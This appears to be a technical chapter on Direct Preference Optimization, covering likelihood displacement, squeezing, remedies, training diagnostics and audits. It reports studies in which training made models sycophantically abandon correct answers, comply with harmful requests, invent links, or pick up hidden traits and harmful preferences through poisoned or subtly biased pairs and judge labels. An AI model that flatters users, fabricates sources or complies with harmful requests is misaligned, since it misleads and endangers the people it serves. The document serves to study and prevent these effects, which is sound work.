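Their experiment on answering users' messages began this way, with Pythia-2.8B, a base model without instruction training. After DPO, the results were as good as or better than those from picking the best of 128 samples from the fine-tuned model, which is far too slow for normal use. They didn't report a run without the warm start, so we don't know what effect it had.

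Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, treat the warm start as a setting to tune, along with the source of the responses. They trained 225 models with each of four algorithms, including DPO. Some runs began from the initial checkpoint and others from a version fine-tuned on the chosen responses. The pairs came either from the dataset or from new samples by the checkpoint about to be trained. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores, with the best DPO run for each model and dataset:

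| Model | Dataset | Initial | After SFT on chosen responses | Best DPO run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B (Tülu 3 SFT) | Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 23.0 | 47.7 |
| Llama 8B (Tülu 3 SFT) | UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 9.8 | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 25.3 | 42.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 13.4 | 38.8 |

A stronger Llama model wrote the responses in Magpie-Air, while those in UltraFeedback were generally worse than the two models' own, so most algorithms did best with the dataset's responses on Magpie-Air and with fresh samples on UltraFeedback. A warm start is therefore reasonable for a base model, or when the chosen responses are clearly better than the model's own. Otherwise, it can make the model worse before DPO begins.

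After a warm start, the reference model has to be the fine-tuned checkpoint. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the chosen response from −120 to −90 and that of the rejected response from −80 to −75. If the old model is the reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward gap is already 2.5 before DPO begins. The loss then starts at 0.079, and the factor that scales the pair's gradient is 0.076. With the fine-tuned checkpoint as the reference, the loss starts at 0.693 and the factor is 0.5.

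### How the loss can improve while the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how the two log-probabilities have changed relative to each other. For the triplet above, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the starting model as the reference, here are two possible results of training:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Implicit reward gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −120 | −80 | 0 | 0.693 |
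| Result 1 | −118 | −85 | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| Result 2 | −125 | −95 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

In Result 1, the chosen response rises by 2 and the rejected one falls by 5, so the gap is $0.1 \times (2 + 5) = 0.7$. In Result 2, the chosen response falls by 5, which makes it about 148 times less likely. The loss is still lower than in Result 1 because the rejected response falls by 15.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. It happens because the two responses usually share words, topic and style, so an update that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* describes the same effect between responses with similar meanings.

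These two responses lose a negligible amount of probability, since together they started with about $2 \times 10^{-35}$. The updates matter because they also change the model's next-word probabilities in many other texts.

### Why pushing down unlikely words makes it worse

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain where the probability goes. Suppose the rejected response has already diverged from the chosen one, and a training step pushes down its next word. With a step size of 1, the step lowers that word's logit by 1 minus its probability and raises every other word's logit by that word's own probability. The words that were already likely therefore gain most:

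| Next word | Likely rejected word: before | After | Unlikely rejected word: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely alternative | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second alternative | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Third alternative | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Rejected word | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

Lowering the probability of a likely rejected word frees enough probability for every alternative to gain a little. If the rejected word was already unlikely, lowering it frees almost none, and the top word gains at the expense of the others. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. If the chosen and rejected words competed for the same position, raising the chosen word would cancel the effect. After the responses diverge, nothing cancels the downward pressure on the rejected word, and shared parameters carry its effects into similar contexts.

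Rejected responses from other models are more likely than the model's own samples to contain words to which the model assigns low probability, so they carry a greater risk of squeezing. Training also makes rejected responses less likely, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that squeezing therefore intensifies late in a DPO run.

Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 5,000 triplets, tracking several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and paraphrases of both all became less likely. To find where the probability went, they recorded the model's most likely next word at every position in each chosen response. The total log-probability of these words rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. Eight epochs is longer than a normal run, but the result shows how a model can become very confident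 in a few phrases and begin to repeat them. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that probability can also shift to a response that was already likely after SFT, whether or not that response is good.

### Testing own and borrowed responses on each side

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes three symptoms of DPO training: the rejected response's likelihood drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing rejected responses, and probability disperses to responses outside the dataset.

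The researchers first reproduced the symptoms in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The chosen responses gained probability at first, then lost it to the two unseen ones. The effect was mildest when the chosen and rejected responses both started out likely, as they would if the model had generated them itself.

Next they trained two Baichuan2 models on maths problems. For the models' own pairs, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight samples. The borrowed chosen responses were the dataset's solutions, and Qwen1.5-7B wrote the borrowed rejected ones. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks:

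| Chosen | Rejected | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Own | Own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Borrowed | Own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Own | Borrowed | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Borrowed | Borrowed | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Both models did best when the chosen and rejected responses were their own. When both responses were borrowed, the smaller model's score fell by 5.4 points but the larger one's rose by 2.1, so borrowed data do not always degrade DPO. In the two mixed settings, where only one response was borrowed, the model could also tell chosen from rejected responses by their style. Pairing correct textbook solutions with the model's own mistakes in maths achieved almost nothing here.

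Yan and colleagues blame an imbalance in the loss. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the loss's derivative with respect to that probability grows without limit, while its derivative with respect to the chosen response's probability shrinks. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes a similar argument from the shape of the logarithm.

However, training adjusts the model's parameters, which act on log-probabilities, and the loss pushes the chosen response's log-probability up as hard as it pushes the rejected response's down. The rejected response probably falls further because many words in a fluent response are already likely in context and have little room to rise, whereas a word's log-probability can fall without limit.

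### When displacement reverses what the model learns

Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to a single prompt and one-word answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After a round of SFT on the preferred words, they ran DPO on one pair of words and recorded the chosen word's lowest probability, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Training pair | Chosen word's probability | Words that gained |
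|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |

The first result is harmless, because the model still agrees. In the third, training a model to answer "No" made it more likely to answer "Yes". If the model placed words on a single scale, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1, training it to prefer "No" to "Never" would move it up the scale, toward "Yes". Real models use thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same geometry determines which words become more likely.

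They found a more serious case in safety training. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained each model to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so they used a small preference model to pick the better one. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts.

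The models generated these responses themselves, so sampling from the model being trained doesn't prevent displacement. Training on human-labelled responses from various other models caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals. The contrast between the two responses in a pair evidently mattered more here than which model wrote them.

To find risky pairs, Razin and colleagues propose the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

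$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal representations over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score means the model represents them more alike. On subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, higher scores went with larger falls in the chosen responses' probability, while counting the differences in wording was no guide. In the safety experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals.

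### Some decline is harmless

Displacement is common in DPO runs that improve the model, and Razin and colleagues accept that it may often be benign in general instruction following. The RLHF objective requires it in some cases, because its best policy lowers the probability of every response whose reward is below $\beta \log Z$, including responses that win most of their comparisons.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, B beats A in 73% of comparisons, but the best policy at $\beta = 0.5$ still lowers B's probability from 0.300 to 0.268. This happens because C, which has the highest reward, gains so much probability. A developer who saw only A-B pairs might think that training had failed.

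Lowering the probability of rejected responses may also be useful in itself. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that it helps DPO generalise better than SFT. It is riskier when few responses are acceptable, as in maths and reasoning, because probability that leaves a correct answer is likely to go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO harmed performance in these areas.

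A drop in the chosen response's log-probability is therefore a reason to check what the model now writes. Sampling new responses and scoring them with a judge shows whether the probability has moved to better or worse responses.

### Do gradients vanish for unlikely responses?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in their paper on *P2-DPO*, a method for training models that read images, that DPO can't learn from chosen responses to which the reference model assigns very low probability. They reason that as the reference probability approaches zero, the implicit reward goes to infinity, so the factor that scales the gradient goes to zero.

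In this argument, the reference probability shrinks while the policy's probability stays fixed. But the two models are identical at the start of training, so the ratio is 1, the implicit reward is 0 and the factor is 0.5, whether the response's log-probability is −12 or −1,200. The paper also argues that the KL divergence becomes infinite, but this requires a reference probability of exactly zero, which a language model doesn't assign. Raising our chosen response from a log-probability of −120 to a probability of 10% would add about 12 to the KL divergence for that prompt, a penalty of about 1.2 units of reward at $\beta = 0.1$.

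A related problem does occur later in training. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability rises from −120 to −90 while the rejected one's stays at −80. The implicit reward gap is then 3, and the factor scaling the pair's gradient has fallen to 0.047, so the pair has little further effect. Training has taught the model the preference, but the model is still extremely unlikely to write the chosen response. This is one reason to begin with SFT when the chosen responses are good and very different from the model's own.

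### Remedies

**Weighting the pairs.** Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, multiply each pair's loss by a weight for each response, based on its average token probability under the current policy. In the simplest version, our pair gets a weight of $e^{-2} \times e^{-1} \approx 0.05$, and a pair of the model's own samples at −0.5 per token gets 0.37. The own pair counts about seven times as much. The final version also adjusts for how confident the model is on each prompt:

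$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The denominator is the average probability of a word sampled from the policy, so the model's own samples get weights close to 1.

On UltraFeedback, weighting raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 20.6 to 24.4 for a Mistral model and from 28.2 to 33.8 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over five runs. MT-Bench scores barely changed. Better data helped more than weighting, with ordinary DPO reaching 44.2 when trained on pairs drawn from five of Llama's own samples and one GPT-4-turbo response per prompt. Weighting also reduces the influence of good answers that the model rarely writes, though their rarity may be the reason for borrowing them from another model.

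**Adding an SFT term.** The developer can add the chosen response's average negative log-probability per token, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$, to the DPO loss. In the worked example, Result 1 then has a lower total loss than Result 2 if $\alpha$ is above about 0.77. With a weight of 0.1, Result 2 still has the lower loss, so a small SFT term may not stop the decline. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that adding an SFT term largely suppressed the decline.

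In the refusal experiment, the SFT term also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering by CHES score raised the refusal rate more. The SFT term trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, so it suits data where those responses are good and may do harm if they are weak.

Before DPO, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and the rejected responses to make the rejected ones less unlikely. At that point, the model won only 47% of comparisons with one fine-tuned in the usual way. After both models had four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The method makes sense only if the rejected responses are reasonable answers.

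Yan and colleagues instead use a smaller $\beta$ for the rejected response than for the chosen one. This improved on ordinary DPO in maths, but in a poetry task, lowering the rejected response's $\beta$ below about 0.08 did not consistently help.

**Distilling a reward model.** With one label per pair, the chosen response has an observed win rate of 100%, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards grows. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) replace the label with a finite target. They train a reward model on the triplets, then use a squared-error loss to train the policy to match its implicit reward gap to the reward model's gap.

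If the reward model's gap for our pair is 1, Result 2 meets the target exactly and training stops widening the gap. A policy at −115 and −85 would also meet it exactly, so the basic method limits the gap but doesn't fix the level of either response. A more cautious version uses several reward models and adds a KL penalty. Fisch and colleagues found that distillation performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data.

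**Choosing beta.** A larger $\beta$ makes each pair's gradient fade sooner. At $\beta = 0.1$, the sigmoid factor in the gradient falls to 0.047 when the two log ratios differ by 30. At $\beta = 0.003$, they must differ by 1,000. Fisch and colleagues show that when no response appears in more than one pair and the model can fit each one separately, $\beta$ changes only how fast training approaches a degenerate policy. The number of epochs and the learning rate therefore also matter.

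The best value of $\beta$ also depends on where the responses come from. In tests of their own algorithm on Magpie-Air, Matrenok and colleagues found that fresh samples worked better at $\beta = 0.1$, while the stronger model's responses gave the best result overall at 0.003. They say such a low value suits narrow tasks but warn that it would be unstable in a large project that trains many skills at once.

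In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) adapt $\beta$ to each response by dividing it by the policy's probability ratio. When a rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 2, its implicit reward is −1.48, compared with −0.2 under ordinary DPO. The loss therefore becomes small much sooner, which reduces the pressure to lower the response's probability further. The method performed competitively with DPO in their experiments.

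None of these changes is a safe default. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original method after correction for multiple tests. Removing near-identical pairs and fixing the source of the responses should come first.

### What to log during training

A developer should set aside about 500 triplets and record their log-probabilities at regular intervals, along with fresh samples on the same prompts. The implicit reward gap, which many training tools display, is a poor measure of progress by itself. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a study by Pollanen in which larger gaps went with worse scores on logic tasks as $\beta$ varied (a correlation of −0.91).

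| Signal | What it warns of | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The first loss is clearly different from 0.693 | The policy and reference model differ, or their settings do | Load the same checkpoint for both and turn off dropout |
| Borrowed responses are far less likely per token than the model's own | Wrong chat template, or data far from what the model writes | Fix the template, then consider a warm start if the chosen responses are better, or own samples if they aren't |
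| The chosen log-probability falls steadily | Displacement, which may be harmless | Judge fresh samples, and if they are worse, remove similar pairs or add an SFT term |
| The rejected log-probability plunges and samples repeat phrases | Squeezing | Stop earlier, lower the learning rate, or use the model's own rejected responses |
| The implicit reward ranks training pairs much better than held-out ones | Overfitting | Use fewer epochs or more prompts |
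| The KL divergence on fresh samples rises without better scores | Drift outside the data | Raise $\beta$, lower the learning rate, or penalise the divergence directly, as HyPO does |
| Refusals, maths or another skill gets worse while the loss improves | Probability is moving to bad responses | Return to an earlier checkpoint and inspect the pairs for that skill |

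## Checking what else the model learned from its sources

DPO can teach a model habits that nobody intended, even when the training run goes smoothly. A triplet's label records only that one response was better, but training acts on every difference between the two responses. If one model wrote the chosen responses and another wrote the rejected ones, those differences include the usual length and layout of each model's responses, how often it refuses, and how readily it agrees with the user.

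DPO can change how often a model refuses requests, even if the developer only wanted better-written answers. Suppose the model behind the chosen responses refuses 2% of a certain kind of borderline request, the model behind the rejected ones refuses 10%, and the model being trained starts out refusing half. By the ratio formula derived earlier, refusals at DPO's optimum fall to 16% at $\beta = 1$. At the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$, they practically disappear, although the model behind the chosen responses still refuses 2% of the time.

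### Agreement with users

The pairs in that example contain refusals, but a habit can also spread through pairs that contain no examples of it, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. The habit was *sycophantic agreement*, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked every model the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, all of which it could answer correctly, and then objected in 11 ways, such as asking whether it was sure. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

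For the 7B version of Olmo 3 that answers without lengthy reasoning, the rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. Almost half of its preference dataset, Dolci, consists of delta learning pairs, in which a response from Qwen3 32B is chosen over one from Qwen3 0.6B. A judge picked most of the other pairs from the responses of a pool of models. The rate was 38.1% after training on the delta learning pairs alone and 21.1% after training on the judged pairs alone.

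To find out how much the choice of models mattered, the team kept the delta learning prompts, generated new responses with nine models from three families, and trained 15 more versions. The table shows the original pair and five of the others, with each model's own sycophancy rate in brackets:

| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
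| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

Reversing the original pairs almost eliminated the behaviour. Across the different pairs, the log ratio of the two source models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Blank and colleagues conclude that DPO passes on the difference between the sources' tendencies to agree. This would also explain why the model in the first row gave in nearly three times as often as Qwen3 32B.

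The OLMo 2 rows support this account. The smaller OLMo 2 model is the more sycophantic one, and the trained model's sycophancy rate rose only when the smaller model's responses were chosen. The last two rows don't fit. Qwen3 14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, but the trained model's rate doubled when the 14B responses were chosen and halved when they were rejected. Some other difference between larger and smaller models apparently matters too.

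The result also depends on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the SFT checkpoint already gave in 97.5% of the time, so DPO had almost no room to raise the rate. Qwen3 0.6B gave in to these objections slightly more often than Qwen3 32B, at 59.1% against 54.0%. Its near-zero rate in the table may just mean that it tends to repeat its last answer unless the user supplies another. The experiments are convincing evidence that the choice of source models changes how the trained model reacts to objections, but weaker evidence that it picks up the sources' sycophancy.

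The team found a similar effect with Tülu 3. Its SFT checkpoint had a rate of 11.4%, and DPO on the official judged data lowered this to 7.0%. When the team replaced the responses with pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

### Explanations that the controls exclude

Only 4% of Dolci's pairs have more than one turn. The user makes a factual correction in just 11 of those pairs, and none of the 11 shows sycophantic agreement. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the dataset contains examples of models giving in.

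Another possibility is that the labels reward agreement in general. A language-model judge found that 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with a view the user held. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. This suggests that the labels mostly favour correcting the user.

Imitating the chosen responses can't explain the full effect either. SFT on those responses raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other preference methods, which also learn from rejected responses, gave rates between 32% and 45%.

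The team also could not trace the habit to a small group of pairs. They used the model's internal activations to find the pairs most similar to the change in behaviour, but removing 60,000 of them did not reduce the rate. The method may have picked the wrong pairs. However, training on random subsets of the delta learning pairs also suggests that the signal is spread across many pairs. The rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000.

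A signal too weak to notice in any one pair can still add up over many pairs. Suppose each pair pushes a habit up by 0.01 on average, with random variation of 1 in either direction. Nobody could detect the push by reading pairs. But over 100,000 pairs, the pushes add up to 1,000, while the random variation adds up to about 316.

In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of accumulation. From ordinary preference datasets, they selected pairs that were slightly correlated with a target behaviour, though most had no visible connection to it. Models trained on one such subset replied in a language that never appeared in the data. The effects carried over to other model families. In earlier experiments at Anthropic, by contrast, a model passed on a favourite animal through number sequences, but not reliably to a student built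 on a different base model.

None of this explains how ordinary answers teach a model to give in to objections. The ratio formula covers responses like those in the pairs, which contain almost no objections, so the model must be generalising from some other difference between the sources, which Blank and colleagues don't identify. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) notes that there are several theories of such side effects, but testing them requires more examples than researchers have so far.

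### A general benchmark can miss the change

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same Dolci data and got a different result. Scores on general sycophancy benchmarks barely changed after DPO, partly because the SFT checkpoint already scored high. But the model became more likely to flatter users who sent speculative ideas about physics, which a developer who ran only the general benchmarks would have missed.

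The team had found the physics pairs before training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, to find which features were more active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. These differences predicted how the model's outputs would change, with an $R^2$ of 0.9 for features across the whole dataset and 0.58 for features tied to a particular kind of prompt.

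The method also showed that some pairs rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and the model refused fewer such requests after DPO. It also added more links when users asked for help with sensitive subjects, and almost all of those links were made up. The team tried to prevent four of the prompt-specific habits by adjusting the data or the training, but only the made-up links decreased by a statistically reliable amount.

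### Safety training with several models' responses

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how the source of the responses affects safety training. They took six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each already through SFT, and trained them with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts. The prompts stayed the same while the source of the pairs changed. The table gives the share of 100 harmful test requests that the trained models answered in full, averaged over the six:

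| Chosen over rejected | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Dataset's human-chosen response over the model's own | 57% |
| Larger open model's response over the model's own | 55% |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 54% |
| Best over worst from six models of similar size | 28% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% |
| Best over worst from 11 models, including GPT-4o | 22% |
| Best over worst of the model's own responses | 14% |

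The rate was lowest for all six models when the pairs came from the model's own responses. In a separate comparison on general-purpose prompts, the source of the pairs changed average benchmark scores by at most about 2 points, so those benchmarks would not have revealed a problem of this kind.

The first three rows exaggerate the effect of the source, because nobody checked that the outside response in those datasets was the safer one. It is fairer to compare the rows where a reward model picked the best and worst responses, which show 14% for the model's own responses and 22% or 28% for mixed ones.

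Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned to recognise who wrote each response, not what made it safe. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses nearly perfectly. Such a sudden drop is a useful warning sign, but the feature that identifies the writer is harder to find. One model trained on the human-chosen responses had a harmful answer rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after the team matched the lengths of the two responses, 60% after they removed stray formatting and 53% after they matched relevance to the prompt. With 100 test requests, all of these changes could be due to chance.

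Training a model on its own responses can also make it less safe. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues described earlier, it reduced refusals because most pairs contained two refusals. The two results are compatible if a model's own responses help only when one response in the pair is clearly safer than the other.

Sometimes the cause is visible in the labels. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study by the interpretability company Goodfire, looked at OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, the model refused certain harmful requests, but after DPO it often complied if the request also specified a length or format. In the pairs most closely linked to this change, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the 30,000 most suspicious of 378,000 pairs cut harmful responses by 63%, and swapping their labels instead cut them by 78%.

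### A judge can pass on a preference by itself

Sampling both responses from the same model removes the differences between sources, but the judge can still introduce a preference. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B write number sequences. A second copy of the model, prompted to love a particular animal, chose the preferred sequences, although none of them had anything to do with animals.

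After DPO on these labels, the first copy's preference for cats in multiple-choice questions was 5.5 points higher than after training with a neutral judge. With the labels swapped, it was 7.9 points lower than with the neutral judge. The effect was weaker for pandas. The setup probably favours transfer, because the judge and student were copies of the same model and the labels came from the judge's token probabilities rather than a written verdict. Even so, the result shows that a judge's unrelated preferences can affect a model through the labels alone.

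### The same harmful preferences in a reward model and in DPO

RLHF and DPO can use the same triplets, so it would be convenient if one safety check could cover both. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, give reason to doubt this. They made 1,000 pairs of medical advice and another 1,000 of financial advice, and in each pair they labelled the harmful answer as chosen. They used each set to train two open reward models, and also the two language models from which those reward models had been built. The test used 799 new pairs on eight subjects, written by a different model. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful answer:

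| Model tested | Llama 3.1 8B, medical pairs | Llama 3.1 8B, financial pairs | Qwen3 8B, medical pairs | Qwen3 8B, financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model before training | 24.8% | 24.8% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Language model after SFT | 54.2% | 56.1% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| Language model after DPO | 66.8% | 71.2% | 30.0% | 30.9% |
| Reward model after training | 87.6% | 95.5% | 91.5% | 95.7% |

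A breakdown by subject in the same paper gives 97.6% for the Llama reward model trained on financial pairs. Before training, the model favoured no harmful answers. Afterwards, it favoured harmful answers on career, legal and home safety questions as well, though its training pairs covered only one subject.

The gap between the methods is large, but they were measured differently. The reward models give each answer a score. For the language models, Puri and Prakash compared the average log-probability per token of the two answers, which also depends on how likely each wording already was before training. For example, if a harmful answer starts at −1.2 per token and a sound one at −0.9, and DPO moves them to −1.15 and −1.1, the implicit reward now favours the harmful answer. But the sound answer is still more likely, so the test doesn't count this as a harmful preference. The difference between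 DPO and reward modelling may therefore be smaller than the table shows.

The models' written answers are a more practical test. On eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training subjects, with 800 responses in total, the DPO-trained model gave no misaligned answers, while 1.2% to 8% of answers were misaligned after SFT. The Llama reward models scored prepared pairs of answers to the same questions and gave the harmful answer the higher score in 17% of cases after medical training and 37% after financial training.

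A clean DPO model therefore doesn't show that a reward model trained on the same file is safe. The reward model will score responses to prompts that the triplets never covered, and reinforcement learning will push the policy towards whatever scores well. In earlier results, reward models carried preferences over to new wording better than DPO's implicit reward did, which may also help a harmful preference to spread. Puri and Prakash did not train a policy with the altered reward models, so harm to a finished RLHF model is plausible, but they have not demonstrated it.

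A standard benchmark might not reveal the problem. The Llama reward model lost only about 5 points overall on RewardBench 2, a general test for reward models. The developer should test the reward model directly on pairs about subjects outside its training data, including pairs in which the more reassuring answer is wrong. Training on even a harmless preference can interfere with a reward model's other judgments. In a control run, Puri and Prakash trained the Llama reward model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, and it then favoured the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs.

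### Auditing the finished model

The developer runs the trained model and its starting checkpoint on the same prompts with the same settings, concentrating on behaviours that the judge's instructions never mentioned. The prompts should include objections to both correct and incorrect answers, since a model that has become better at accepting real corrections isn't necessarily sycophantic. They should also include harmful requests with and without formatting instructions, harmless requests that sound harmful, and requests for links.

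With 1,000 prompts and a rate near 12%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.5 percentage points, so a rise of 4 points would stand out. Measuring rare behaviours takes more prompts, because even if 800 independent responses contain no failures, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%.

This comparison shows that a behaviour changed during training, but not why, and it misses any change that none of the prompts bring out. Reading the two models' responses side by side may suggest further tests. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an automated aid that searches for a prompt stating the trait hidden in a set of preference pairs.

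If a behaviour has changed, two control runs from the same starting checkpoint can narrow down the cause. One uses the same pairs with the labels reversed. The other uses the same prompts and number of pairs, but draws both responses from one model and has a judge choose between them. If a judge labelled the original dataset, the same judge should be used here.

| Original pairs | Reversed pairs | Both responses from one model | Most likely cause |
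|---|---|---|---|
| Rate rises | Rate falls | Little change | A difference between the sources |
| Rate rises | Rate falls | Rate rises | The judge's preferences |
| Rate rises | Rate rises | Rate rises | The prompts or the training settings |

The reversed run shows whether the direction of the labels matters, but not which difference between the responses is responsible. Training on reversed pairs can also damage the model. When Blank and colleagues reversed the Qwen3 pairs, accuracy on MMLU was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% for the original direction, and about a fifth of the answers contained no readable choice. A low rate of some bad habit in such a model is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the labels' direction.

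The single-source run removes the differences between authors, but it usually also changes the quality of the responses and the gap between them. Another run with random labels helps separate the judge's influence from the effects of training itself. Repeating the original run with a different random seed shows how much the rate varies by chance.

When many models contributed to a dataset, the developer can test each one's influence by retraining without its pairs and comparing the result with a run that leaves out the same number of random pairs. Goodfire reduced harmful responses in OLMo 2 by 84% by dropping every pair that involved any of four models, out of 20 in the pool. But each of its ranking methods produced a different set of four, so a successful removal doesn't prove that those models were the only cause. If several models share a habit, leaving out only one of them may change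 nothing.

Tracing a behaviour to individual pairs is even less reliable. The Alignment Forum post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that, for most behaviours, removing the training examples that standard methods identified as responsible did no better than removing examples at random. If one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one, the developer can't leave out either source without discarding the whole dataset. The developer then has to replace one of the models, preferably with one that shows the unwanted habit about as often as the remaining model, or have a judge choose from a larger pool. After either change, the developer has to run the first comparison again.
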